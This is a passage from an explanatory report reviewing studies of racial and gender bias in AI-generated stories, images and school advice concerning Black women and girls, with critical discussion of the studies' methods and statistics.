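Researchers can also ask people from the communities depicted to identify misrepresentations. For *TALES* (2025), a study of stories set in India, community members marked more than 2,900 misrepresentations in 540 stories, with at least one in 88% of the stories. This method doesn't need population figures for comparison, but it cannot detect characters who are left out.

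The subordination ratio avoids much of the dispute because it compares a model's stories with each other. It is hard to see why the share of students called Jamal should be five times as high among those who need help, whatever the right overall share is. Real differences in school results might justify some gap, but the prompts contained no reason to link a name with struggling. The objection therefore weakens claims about exactly how many Black women are missing more than it weakens claims about the roles Black characters get.

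### Effects on readers

Shieh and colleagues, like Vassel and colleagues, argue that the stories could do harm through stereotype threat, in which a reminder of a negative stereotype about one's group lowers performance on a test. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson reported this effect in Black students in 1995. Names and pronouns in the stories resemble words that psychologists have used as reminders in stereotype threat experiments, but neither team tested readers.

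The argument is plausible, but reading a story on a screen for homework differs from taking a laboratory test, and most readers see a handful of stories rather than half a million. A girl called Keisha would be very unlikely to come across a Keisha who is failing a class. She would be much more likely to find no one with a name like hers, and studies of stereotype threat provide little evidence about how that would affect her.

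*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* provides more direct evidence about gender. In its experiments, people judged characters with the help of descriptions from GPT-3.5. Stereotyped descriptions strengthened people's existing bias, neutral ones removed it, and descriptions that went against the stereotype reversed it. Because the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to write each kind, the experiments show that a model's descriptions can influence judgements, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. They did not test race, so they did not measure the effect on how readers see Black women.

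## Analyses of generated pictures of Black women

A realistic portrait has to show skin colour, hair and facial features, while a story can leave a character's race unstated. Researchers can therefore study who appears in generated pictures without guessing race from names. They still have to decide what race each generated person appears to be, and they often use software to do it.

### What the training pictures contain

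To train an image generator, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and have the model predict the noise from each noisy picture and its caption. They adjust the model slightly after each wrong prediction, until it can remove noise well enough to make new pictures.

The model learns what "Black woman" looks like from pictures captioned with those words. If pornographers wrote many of the captions containing a phrase, as they wrote many of the pages Google once returned for "black girls", the phrase will tend to produce sexual pictures. If few captioned pictures show a dark-skinned woman with a stethoscope, the model has few examples of that combination to learn from.

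LAION-5B, the best-known collection of training pictures, holds 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that anyone can download, trained it on this collection. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million web addresses from the collection's two main parts. They managed to download 464,161 pictures, in which software found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, then estimated each person's age, gender and race.

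FairFace and DeepFace both classified 50% to 60% of the faces as white. FairFace classified 57% to 61% as men, and DeepFace classified more than 70% as men. People aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented, and there were few older women. The share of Black people was below the roughly 16% that each of six racial groups would have in an equal split, which is only one possible baseline.

DeepFace found fewer Black women than would be expected if race and gender were unrelated, while FairFace found slightly more. The researchers scored the difference on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, if 8% of faces were Black and 40% were women, the expected share of Black women would be 3.2%, and an actual share of 2.4% would score −0.25.

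Labelling errors could explain the disagreement. The products tested in *Gender Shades* misjudged gender most often for darker-skinned women, and a program that mistakes some Black women for men will undercount Black women. FairFace's reported accuracy in classifying race is 93.7% for white faces and 75.4% for others. The team also studied a cleaned 2024 version of LAION-5B, so the results do not exactly describe the pictures used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

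In November 2023 the artist Minne Atairu searched LAION's database for "blonde braids" and "blonde box braids". The results over-represented white women and lighter-brown Black women, according to Atairu's *Visual Supplement for Blonde Braids Study*. Atairu had also asked the image generator Midjourney for Black identical twins with blonde braids. In a statement on the art site Verse, Atairu says the result resembled fraternal twins with blonde, permed waves. The imbalance in LAION's data may explain Midjourney's output, but one search and one portrait cannot prove that it does.

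### Who appeared in the early pictures

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of the face of" people matching ten descriptions and ten occupations. They made 100 pictures for each, and judged those for the descriptions by eye. Pictures of "an attractive person" usually had features such as pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair, while "exotic" produced darker skin and Afro hair. Pictures of "a poor person" showed dark skin and stereotypically Black features. When the team asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces were still dark-skinned, though some now had blue eyes.

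For the occupations, the team used CLIP, the model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for photographs of people who had described themselves as white, Black or Asian, and assigned each generated face to the closest average. This method classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of real ones in the United States. Every generated housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was a woman, and a smaller share of the housekeepers were white than in the real workforce. The team scored race and gender separately, so the results don't show how many of the images for any job depicted Black women.

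Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested a later version of Stable Diffusion by generating 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. The prompts asked for a person, man, woman or person of nonbinary gender, and some also named a continent or one of 27 countries. To compare two prompts, the researchers used CLIP to convert each picture into a list of numbers, scored the similarity of every picture from one prompt to every picture from the other, and averaged the 2,500 scores. A score of 1 means that the lists for two pictures point in the same direction.

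Pictures of "a person" were much closer to those of "a person from the USA" (0.77) than to those of "a person from Africa" (0.41) or Ethiopia (0.34). They were also closer to pictures of "a man" (0.64) than of "a woman" (0.59), but this gap is small, so the evidence for a Western default is stronger than for a male one. The scores show that African women were far from the model's default, but not how many of the 50 "persons" were Black, because Ghosh and Caliskan chose not to label faces by race.

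### Which women the models sexualised

While making these pictures, Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion had blacked out some of its own output as potentially unsafe, particularly for women from Latin America. They ran the remaining pictures through a program that scores sexual content from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Average sexual-content score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
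| Woman from Peru | 0.63 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

Latin American women fared worst by a wide margin. Ethiopia is the only country in the table with a mostly Black population, and its score is less than half that of the United States. Ghosh and Caliskan describe the pattern as the sexualisation of women of colour, which fits Latin America but not Ethiopia or Japan. They also describe Egyptian women as sexualised, although Egypt's score is lower than that of the United States.

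Results for one country may not apply to Black women everywhere, and pictures with a low sexual score can still show a different stereotype. Bianchi and colleagues found that the prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced pictures of men who looked malnourished. If "Ethiopia" appears mostly in the captions of news and charity photographs, the women in generated pictures may also look poor rather than sexual.

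*Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* also complicates the claim that generators mainly sexualise women of colour. Prompts about women accounted for 69.2% of the sexual content and prompts about men for 30.8%. White people were the largest group in pictures of nudity and sex, at 37.8%. But that could be because the model draws white people most often, even if it sexualises a larger share of the Black women it draws. Results for adults may not apply to children, since *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports more revealing clothing on Black girls than on white girls.

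### What developers changed

OpenAI tried to correct such biases in its generator DALL-E by filtering and rebalancing the training pictures, though it did not fully disclose its methods. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E varied skin tone when the prompt named an occupation, but still drew a simpler, more worn-down house beside "an African man" than beside "an American man". They suspect that OpenAI had concentrated on occupations because researchers had studied those most.

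In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures of German soldiers from 1943 with dark skin, and Google suspended the feature, as *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) recounts. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It began restoring the ability to generate pictures of people that August.

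The episode suggests that correcting for erasure should depend on whether the prompt leaves race open, as "a doctor" does and "a German soldier in 1943" mostly does not. It does not prove that all such correction is a mistake, as is sometimes claimed. Adding Black people to pictures of German soldiers does nothing for the Black women whom the generator leaves out of pictures of doctors, and it obscures the Nazi regime's persecution of Black people.

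Many newer image generators pass the user's words through a language model, which follows standing instructions from the developer (a system prompt). *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators with four that had no language model, using 1,024 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The generators with a language model followed prompts more closely, but their pictures were more demographically skewed. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. A user who asks for a woman to counter one stereotype may therefore get even less racial variety.

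Removing the system prompt weakened the link between occupations and gender in the model's internal representation of the text. Park and colleagues then had the language model write new instructions for each request, varying only the traits the user had left open. This reduced the skew with almost no loss of accuracy in following prompts. Their prompts focused on occupations, so the experiment does not show whether the method would avoid Google's mistake in cases where the user names no race but the setting implies one.

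Corrections for sexual content have also had limited reach, because a company that lets people download its image generator cannot make them keep its safeguards. *Investigating toxicity and Bias*, which included prompts meant to elicit harmful pictures, reports that 55% of the output from Stable Diffusion 3 was safe, compared with 18% from Epic Realism, a model that other people had adapted.

### Newer generators

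The male default no longer holds for every model. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestrio made 400 pictures per prompt with each model and used DeepFace to classify them:

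| Classified as | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,499 (93.7%) | 470 (29.4%) |
| White | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) |
| Black | 0 (0.0%) | 38 (2.4%) |

Almost all the people Gemini drew were women, and DeepFace classified none of them as Black. An audit of gender alone would have missed this. If the pictures had matched the US population, about 218 of every 1,600 would have shown Black people. The US baseline is debatable because the prompts name no country, but any plausible baseline would be above zero.

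Captions may help explain this absence of Black women. Balestrio cites research by Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan in which CLIP tended to label white and male faces simply "person" and to specify race or gender for others. A generator that learned the same pattern could draw Black women when a prompt specifies them but never when it asks for "a person".

Results also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT Image 1.5 generated women in 0.8% of pictures of "a human being" and 72.5% of pictures of "someone". A study using only one of these prompts could have reported an overwhelming male default or a clear female one.

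The white default has also weakened in at least one model. For *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 prompts that named an occupation, an American place or a surname. They made 100 pictures per prompt with Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell, and compared the results with census data. Stable Diffusion, the model behind the early findings, now under-represented white people and drew many more Asian people than expected from the census. All three models still under-represented Black people. Imagen produced only 172 pictures of people classified as Black, about 1% of its total, even though the team had deliberately included jobs, places and surnames common among Black Americans.

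Mucher and colleagues summarised each model's distance from the census with this formula:

**distance = ½ × (the sum, over all racial groups, of the gap between the group's share of pictures and its share of the population)**

For a city that is half Black and half white, a generator scores 0.3 whether it shows 20% or 80% of residents as Black. The average distance was 0.31 for both Imagen and Flux and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. Imagen therefore scores better than Stable Diffusion on the overall measure, although it generated the fewest Black people of the three.

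These were fast, cheap versions, and more expensive models from the same companies may behave differently. Companies can also change a model without notice, so even a recent count applies only to the version the researchers tested.

Specifying a nationality in the prompt makes the people pictured more varied but can introduce other stereotypes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, sometimes where it was impractical for the activity. People from Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa were disproportionately shown this way.

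### Judging the race of someone who does not exist

Researchers can't ask a generated woman how she identifies, so they have to classify her by appearance, and raters don't always agree. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all their pictures, and two members of the team independently classified 300 of them. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people scored 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini. Raters disagreed most about who looked Hispanic, a category that can include Black women.

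Balestrio's results call for more caution, because DeepFace's racial classifications do not match the skin colours measured in the same pictures. Separate software sorted skin colour into the six Fitzpatrick types. Only about four of GPT Image 1.5's 1,600 pictures fell into type IV, and none into the two darkest types. At least 34 of the 38 people whom DeepFace classified as Black must therefore have had skin measured as type III or lighter. DeepFace classified nobody in Gemini's pictures as Black, although roughly 33 of those pictures fell into the two darkest types.

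Both results are possible, since some Black people have light skin and some dark-skinned people are not Black, but errors also seem likely. DeepFace's reported accuracy on race is 68% on a standard set of faces, and bright lighting or make-up can change the measured skin colour. The finding that GPT Image 1.5 draws mostly light-skinned people is secure, because about 90% of its pictures fell into the two lightest types. Gemini's figure of 95.9% white is less secure, because 71% of its pictures for the prompt "a person" fell into types III and IV, which could include many people whom a human rater would not call white.

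### Skin tone and sameness

Image generators also differ in how light they make Black people's skin, which a count of Black faces does not measure. Mucher and colleagues measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among people classified as Black, the average was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Flux gave lighter skin to Black people in some jobs associated with women, such as nail technician and nursing assistant. The team found no statistically significant link between lighter skin and higher pay.

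Prompts about beauty mostly produce pictures of people with light skin. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 pictures from descriptions of beauty and ugliness, and asked women and non-binary social media users to rate 1,200 of them. They report lighter skin in 86.5% of the pictures and explicit content in 22%. Those figures do not show whether the darker-skinned women were more likely to be sexualised.

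Image generators also seem to give Black people less varied faces. Mucher and colleagues calculated how similar faces within a group were to each other, then subtracted their similarity to faces in other groups. In all three models, pictures of Black people were more alike than those of other groups on the study's combined measures. In Imagen, the average similarity was 0.405 among the darkest-skinned faces and 0.183 among faces of medium lightness, but the darkest group had only 40 pictures.

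Part of this sameness may come from the measuring tool. The team used face recognition software to compare the faces, and the tests of British police software showed that such programs can confuse Black women with one another. A program that overestimates how similar real Black women's faces are would also make generated ones look too uniform. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the same measurement on photographs of real women.

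Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, gave two image models 1,002 artificial faces and asked them to make each person "look" Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, and also gay or straight. Google's model almost never refused, while OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces. A classifier could tell the "Hispanic" versions from the "White" ones with 99.8% accuracy. This shows that the models apply consistent visual cues for race, but it does not measure how stereotyped the faces are, because a change of skin colour alone could produce such a result.

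### Hair

Hairstyles are a more detailed test of how well image generators depict Black women. Blanca Burch, a graduate of Spelman College, a historically Black women's college, made more than 600 pictures of hairstyles with Adobe Firefly, DALL-E, Ideogram and Midjourney. She showed people 20 to 40 pictures at a time and asked which style they saw. In *Spelman College Graduate Blanca Burch Launches Study That Exposes AI's Shortcomings*, Burch told AfroTech that the generators could produce box braids but were unreliable on lemonade braids and different kinds of locs. Shine My Crown's *Spelman Scholar Exposes AI's Blind Spot in Representing Black Women's Hairstyles* adds that they confused twists, Fulani braids and cornrows. When asked for a "pineapple", a high gathered style for curly hair, they put a fruit on the woman's head or turned her hair green.

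Burch required agreement from 51% of respondents, so a picture could pass even if nearly half saw a different style. The result also depends on whether the respondents know the styles. The reports' examples establish a recurring kind of failure, but the reports give no error rate for each generator, so they don't measure how common it is.

In August 2025 the workplace consultant Janice Gassam Asare tested how software judges a Black woman's hair. She used DALL-E to make four pictures of a Black woman and four of a white woman, both in their late thirties and dressed alike. The pictures showed the Black woman with straight hair, a big afro, a very short afro or braids, and the white woman with straight hair, a pixie cut, a bob or long curls. Asare then had three AI tools assess the pictures for traits such as professionalism and intelligence.

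AfroTech reports that all three tools gave the Black woman her highest professionalism score when she had straight hair. Clarifai and Amazon Rekognition did not label her intelligent when she wore braids, but did with her other hairstyles. Anthropic's Claude rated the braids more positively and gave its highest intelligence rating to the very short afro. None of the tools marked the white woman down for her hair.

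The preference for straight hair resembles the "unprofessional hairstyles" that Bonnie Kamona found on Google in 2016, but eight pictures are very weak evidence. There was only one picture of each style, so any other difference between two pictures could have changed the score. Asare's own account, *i tested ai on different black hairstyles*, describes asking DALL-E to change the hair, and a generator can alter the face and expression at the same time. The picture with braids also got a lower happiness score, and some tools failed to recognise the woman as the same person across styles, so she may have looked less cheerful or like a different person in that picture.

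The test is a good reason to run a larger one. Researchers could photograph many Black and white women in wigs of each style, keep their expressions and the lighting the same, and repeat every rating several times. They would also need evidence that employers use such ratings, since no photograph can show how intelligent a woman is.

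## Experiments on how models judge and depict Black girls

Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova, computer scientists at Princeton, tested whether AI systems share the adultification bias that psychologists have measured in people. For *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, they ran tests from November 2024 to April 2025. They asked language models to rate girls of different races, had the models invent pairs of girls and decide what should happen to each, and asked people to judge AI-generated pictures. In January 2025, GPT-4o and Meta's chatbot could both define adultification bias correctly, though a model may still show the bias even if it can define it.

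### Direct ratings

The first test asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how defiant or how mature Black, white, Asian and Latina girls are. Seven traits related to adultification. Three others ("sweet", "kind" and "gentle") served as a baseline. Castleman and Korolova asked each question 50 times per race and averaged the answers:

| Model | Black girls, adultification traits | White girls, adultification traits | Gap | Gap on baseline traits |
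|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.79 | 2.06 | +0.73 | +0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.67 | 3.35 | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.35 | 3.48 | +0.88 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.66 | 3.70 | +0.96 | +0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.83 | 3.12 | +1.71 | +0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.50 | 3.19 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 1.83 | 2.42 | −0.59 | +0.77 |

The paper's description of its method lists six models, but its results cover seven, including Llama-3-8B. The main text gives Llama-3.1-70B's rating for white girls as 3.10, while the appendix gives it as 3.12.

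Six of the seven models rated Black girls higher than white girls on the adultification traits. GPT-4o did the opposite, which Castleman and Korolova think may be a sign of overcorrection in training.

Every model also rated Black girls as sweeter, kinder and gentler, so part of the gap may reflect a tendency to give Black girls higher numbers on any trait. The average gap was 0.62 points on the adultification traits and 0.43 on the baseline traits, which leaves about 0.19 points specific to adultification. That difference is uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B gave Black girls the maximum score on all three baseline traits, so their baseline gaps could not have been larger, which may have inflated the difference. GPT-4o's reversed result reduces it, and without that model the gaps are 0.82 and 0.37, a difference of 0.45. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a slightly larger gap on the baseline traits,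 so its ratings are not evidence of adultification.

The seven adultification traits also include "innocent", but a high rating on that trait would count against adultification, and Castleman and Korolova do not mention reversing the scale. They treat the ratings only as a first check, because a model's answers to fixed-choice questions can be quite different from what it writes when given more freedom.

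### Pairs of invented girls

The second test used names instead of stating race. In one scenario, two students called Erin and Latasha were both acting out. The model had to invent a profile for each, including her age, behaviour, grades and personal problems, and then assign them detention or suspension. In the other scenarios, it had to decide which of two girls had committed a minor crime and which was wrongly accused, which had the more intimate date, and which should be tested for sexually transmitted infections. The last scenario reflects evidence that American emergency departments have tested Black girls for such infections unnecessarily.

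Castleman and Korolova used 25 names for each racial group and 240 prompts for each scenario, and randomised the order of the names and outcomes. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to choose between two names were 2.5 to 22 times more likely to choose the first, and that order had a larger effect than race. Without randomisation, an effect of name order could have been mistaken for an effect of race.

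Using many names helps researchers avoid mistaking the effect of one name for a difference between groups. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every minority patient's pain as more severe than a white man's. The whole difference came from one name, Greg Baker, which the model rated lower than any other. The model gave ordinary ratings to a second white man's name.

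The bias score is a difference between two proportions:

**bias = (share of Black girls given the harsher outcome) − (share of white girls given the harsher outcome)**

Suppose a model suspends the Black girl in 139 of 240 pairs and the white girl in the other 101. The shares are 57.9% and 42.1%, so the score is about 0.16. A score of 1 would mean that the model always suspended the Black girl, and 0 would mean that it suspended both equally often. The scores for Black girls compared with white girls were:

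| Scenario | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed guilt | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Harsher school punishment | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| More intimate date | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Test for infections | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

When asked directly, GPT-4o rated Black girls lower than white girls on the adultification traits, but it showed the most bias of any model when it had to make a decision. An audit that relied on direct questions would have missed this bias.

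No model showed a significant bias on guilt, although Goff and colleagues had found that people judged Black boys more culpable than white boys. Castleman and Korolova suggest that developers worked harder on criminal justice because regulators were paying attention to it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Chance might explain some of the smaller scores. If a comparison used 240 pairs and the model suspended exactly one girl in each, the score would have a standard error of about 0.06. GPT-4o's score of 0.16 would then be about two and a half standard errors from zero, but chance could easily produce Llama-3.1-8B's 0.09. The paper reports both scores as statistically significant, which would be possible if the models often gave both girls the same punishment, because the scores would then vary less.

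### Asian girls, Latina girls and missing boys

Castleman and Korolova repeated the test with Asian and Latina names to check whether the bias against Black girls was part of a bias against everyone who is not white. Compared with white girls, GPT-4o scored 0.00 for Asian girls and 0.12 for Latina girls on school punishment. On the test for infections, it scored −0.14 for Asian girls, meaning it chose white girls more often, and 0.10 for Latina girls. Llama-3.1-70B was also significantly less likely to choose Asian girls than white girls for the harsher or more sexualised outcome in three of the four scenarios.

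The results therefore do not fit a general bias against minorities. They also do not fit a bias unique to Black girls, because GPT-4o treated Latina girls in the same way, though less strongly. In the direct ratings, six of the seven models also rated Latina girls higher than white girls on the adultification traits. According to the paper's text, all seven did, but in its table GPT-3.5-Turbo rated them lower.

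The test included no boys, so it cannot measure an interaction between race and gender. If GPT-4o also suspends Darnell more often than Greg, its score of 0.16 might reflect a bias against Black children in general, and the bias against Black boys might be larger.

The models also generated the misbehaviour they recommended punishment for. In the example that Castleman and Korolova print from Llama-3.1-70B, Erin is 16 and talks back to teachers, while Latasha is 17 and has been in a fight that damaged property. Erin gets detention and a meeting with the school counsellor. Latasha gets a suspension, a meeting with the administration and a behaviour contract. Many teachers would make the same decisions given those two profiles. The bias is in the profile the model wrote for each name. The test does not show whether the model would punish Latasha more harshly than Erin for the same behaviour,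 which is the kind of judgement a school would be requesting if it entered a real incident.

### Why might larger models do worse?

Across the four scenarios, the score averaged 0.13 for GPT-4o, 0.01 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.08 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. Castleman and Korolova had expected the GPT models, being larger, to be better aligned than Meta's. *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias*, their summary for general readers, concludes that the bias does not necessarily shrink in newer or larger models. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues had earlier found that larger models also showed more bias in other decisions of this kind.

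The paper leaves the cause to future research. A larger model may have learned more about who tends to have which name and what people write about them. A small model may treat "Latasha" as just another girl's name, while a large one may link it to race, then to stories about Black teenagers, and so write a more detailed and more stereotyped profile. Post-training may not prevent this if it mainly teaches the model to answer blunt questions about race carefully. GPT-4o gave flattering ratings but made biased decisions, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

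Two pairs of models are also weak evidence for a general rule about model size. GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5-Turbo in age and training as well as size. The two Llama models are easier to compare because they belong to the same release, but their scores on school punishment, 0.14 and 0.09, are so close that chance could explain the difference.

### How old the girls in pictures look

For the third test, Castleman and Korolova made 360 pictures with each of four image generators: Meta's, Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Each prompt specified the girl's race (Black or white), one of three ages from 10 to 18, and a general quality of appearance. They then recruited 192 Americans, a third of them Black and a third white, to estimate the age of the person in each picture and rate how much her clothing covered. Six people rated each picture.

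Meta's generator made Black girls look older than white girls of the same stated age, by 0.4 years at age 10, 1.2 years at 14 and 2.2 years at 18. Playground's gaps at those ages were 0.2, 0.8 and 3.5 years. Both generators also drew Black girls in clothing that covered less, by up to 0.27 points on a five-point scale for Meta and 0.77 for Playground. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no consistent gap. Stable Diffusion made Black girls look younger than white girls at 10 and older at 18, and FLUX showed no significant age difference.

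The largest age gaps are therefore in pictures of 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. Among the younger ages, Black girls looked significantly older (at the 5% level) only in Meta's pictures of 14-year-olds. Playground's difference in clothing was significant at every age, so it is stronger evidence of adultification in pictures of children.

The raters may have been biased themselves, since people tend to overestimate the ages of Black children. Their close agreement does not rule this out, because people who share a bias will agree with each other. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that raters recruited in the same way found no consistent gap in the pictures from two of the generators. If the bias lay only in the raters, it should have appeared in all four sets. Comparing the answers of Black and white raters would be a further check.

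Unlike the name test, the picture test did not include Asian or Latina girls, so it does not show whether Meta and Playground treat only Black girls this way or all girls of colour. A generator with equal scores for both groups could still be unsafe for children, because it could depict both inappropriately.

### One picture in four rounds

Jennifer D. Turner, a professor of literacy education, encountered the same problem when she used ChatGPT to make a picture for a keynote address. She wanted the picture to show a Black girl facing discrimination by race, gender and age while shaping her own future. Turner and her niece, the independent researcher Amani R. Danridge-Boston, generated four rounds of pictures, rewriting the prompt after each round. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher Works to Analyze and Reduce Stereotypes of Black Girls* describes the study, which appeared in the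 *Journal of Visual Literacy*.

They analysed the pictures with a framework that Turner had developed from the work of Black feminist scholars. They considered how each Black girl occupied the space of the picture and how the picture represented her identity, voice and agency. To do this, they examined the layout and colours, the girl's size, skin colour, hair, clothes and expression, and where she was looking. Every picture showed a Black girl or woman, so all of them would have passed a test that only counted Black faces.

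ChatGPT drew a suitable range of natural hairstyles, which is better than Blanca Burch's tests of named styles would suggest. Clothing was a bigger problem because the early pictures showed young women not fully dressed, which Turner and Danridge-Boston linked to the Jezebel stereotype. They had to specify items of clothing to prevent this. Later prompts placed the girl at an intersection of roads, each representing a form of oppression, and ChatGPT drew dresses made of the same coloured lines as the roads. Turner saw the strong Black woman stereotype in this, since the girl was wearing the symbols of her oppression.

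That reading is open to doubt because image generators often blend the elements of a prompt, and ChatGPT might have put a white girl in the same dress. The study included no matching pictures of white girls, so it cannot show which problems are specific to Black girls.

They were satisfied with the picture from the fourth round, which has more muted colours and shows the girl in profile, looking beyond the edge of the frame. White lines press in on her body but leave her face clear.

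Turner and Danridge-Boston advise users to assume that the software reflects society's biases, give clear and specific instructions, examine the results with a framework centred on Black women and girls, and keep revising. The clothing example shows that specific wording can work, but the advice relies on a user who recognises the stereotype and has time for four rounds. A child making a picture for homework may accept the first result. Turner plans to work with Black girls next, to learn how they write prompts and what pictures they want.

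### Behaviour plans written from names

Many American teachers now use AI tools designed for schools. Some of these tools can draft a behaviour intervention plan, which sets out how staff should respond to a student's conduct. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, assessed four such tools and found biased behaviour plans among their risks.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test that gave MagicSchool and Google's Gemini the same account of a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. The test used names associated with white students 50 times and names associated with Black students 50 times, half of them girls' names and half boys'. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha,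 it recommended "immediate" responses, and positive reinforcement for desired behaviour. For Kareem, it recommended clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

These tests come closer to real use than the invented profiles did, because the tools received a description of the same misbehaviour for every student. The evidence on Black girls is still limited, since only about 25 of the 100 runs used a Black girl's name and Chalkbeat gives examples instead of counts. The examples suggest less support more clearly than harsher punishment, because an "immediate" response can be gentle. *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025) reports that white girls' names drew more supportive answers and that Black students' names drew shorter, less helpful answers. If Kareem's thin plan is typical,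 Black boys may have fared worse than Black girls.

Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Prothero (2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable*) that the plans for Black students looked "pretty good" one at a time. The differences appeared only when he compared whole sets. A teacher who asks for a single plan for Lakeesha has nothing to compare it with, so telling teachers to review the output cannot solve this problem.

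Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the findings. Google still switched off the shortcut in Google Classroom that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter students' names. This is sensible advice, since a behaviour plan does not need a name, but it works only if teachers follow it.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* recommends against any use of AI for behaviour plans, because such plans should draw on many sources over a long period. The tools have continued to offer similar documents. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of the school version of Gemini, updated in January, found that Gemini would draft notices removing a student from school without the context needed to do this properly.

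### Newer tests of school advice

In a later study of a more ordinary school task, Mei Tan and Lena Phalen of Stanford asked four models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, changing only the writer's description or name. Sparks reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (2026) that the models more often told students of colour to "polish" their writing. They used warmer words with girls, such as "love" and "wonderful", and gave boys more direct criticism and tasks. These results suggest that a Black girl might get praise and surface corrections where a white boy would get help with his argument, but the report gives race and gender separately, so it doesn't show this directly. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were no longer the newest.

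*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models and included Black girls as a group. The researchers had each model act as a school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about 900 short descriptions of students. Each description appeared once with no label and again with each of 14 labels, such as "African American female" or "low-income". The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, then subtracted the score for each unlabelled description from the scores for its labelled versions.

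When the description contained only the label, the models rated Black girls 0.37 points above the unlabelled student in college counselling, about the same as Asian girls (0.36). When the description called the student inconsistent and sometimes disengaged, the models rated Black girls 0.50 points higher in planning for life after graduation. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that training may have overcorrected. Concrete facts reduced the differences, as they had in GPT-4's bicycle offers. The average racial effect fell from 0.15 points with a label alone to 0.06 when the description also gave average grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias, with no significant overall difference for 13 of the 14 groups.

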